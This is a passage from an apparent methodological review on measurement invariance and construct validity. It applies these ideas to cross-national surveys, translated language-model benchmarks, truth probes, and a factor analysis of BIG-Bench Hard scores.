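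A simple example supports the critics of Welzel and colleagues. Adding one point to every score in a single country changes none of the correlations within countries but makes the gap between that country and the others wrong by one point. Correlations between countries can also mislead, because if people in richer countries tend to choose higher answers on any questionnaire, national scores will rise with wealth whether or not the attitude does. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary, similarly questions relying on correlations between national scores and external indices.

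Funder and Gardiner have also questioned the premises of the invariance requirement, and Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, regards invariance as valuable but not always necessary. Using data on social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, Bratt found that simple national averages were practically indistinguishable from factor scores. This suggests that the choice between the two methods made little difference, but it is weaker evidence that the averages are right, because both are calculated from the same answers and a bias common to all the questions would affect both.

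Part of the disagreement disappears once researchers state what they want to compare. *The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano et al., 2025) traces the standards for invariance to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals. Flagging single prompts with an alarm threshold is a decision of this kind, so the strict standards are appropriate. An evaluator does not need invariance to report that models solve fewer problems in the Swahili version of MGSM, because that describes results on a fixed test. Concluding that the models reason less well in Swahili does require invariance or some other evidence about the translation.

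### Invariance without validity

Even full invariance wouldn't show that the researcher has named the variable correctly. Suppose that in every dataset "not" appears in three quarters of the false statements and one quarter of the true ones. A "truth probe" that only detects this word, scoring statements −1 if they contain it and 0 otherwise, averages −0.25 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones. Its unit and zero point are the same in every dataset, and it passes every leave-one-dataset-out test with an AUROC of 0.75.

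If all the statements are uncontroversial, a probe for what most people believe can't be distinguished from a probe for truth. Adding common misconceptions would help tell them apart, because most people believe those statements even though they are false. Adding more datasets of uncontroversial statements wouldn't help.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends stating such expectations before building a test. A nomological network, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, defines a variable by its relations to other variables and to things people can observe. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The researcher lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and builds a benchmark for each. The reasoning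 score is a weighted average of the benchmark scores.

The researcher then compares this score with scores for other abilities. In convergent analysis, the researcher checks that it rises and falls with related abilities, such as working memory. In discriminant analysis, the researcher checks that it is unrelated to abilities that should be separate, such as emotional intelligence. The same approach would work for a truth probe. Its scores should agree with the model's own answers to questions about the same statements. Among equally true statements, its scores should also be unrelated to negation, length and popularity, so the probe that detects "not" would fail the discriminant check.

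If the results contradict the network, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, because the methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, supports this advice. It found recurring problems in the tasks, the scoring and the definitions of what was being measured. But the theory describes human abilities, so it may be wrong for language models, in which working memory may relate differently to reasoning.

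Freiesleben also considers a stricter account by the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who requires that the variable exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for a complex ability such as reasoning, because interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. The requirement is more realistic for a narrow variable such as the truth of a simple statement, since interchange interventions can test whether the network uses what the probe reads.

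In benchmark data, model size can be mistaken for an ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Parameter count explained 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is best explained as a proxy for size, and that an earlier study was wrong to interpret a similar one as "Artificial General Ability".

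Such a factor could pass every level of invariance testing across a benchmark's translations, because a model has the same number of parameters in Swahili as in English.

However, the factor may measure more than size even though it correlates with size, just as children's reading scores rise with age but measure reading ability. Kearns also removed the effect of size from the scores on each task, and the average rank correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of what the tasks have in common must come from something else.

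The factor's dominance seems to depend more on the scale of the scores than on model size. When Kearns allowed for guessing and converted the percentage scores to log-odds, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance. Adding model size to that analysis left the figures almost the same, at 41%, 36% and 14%.
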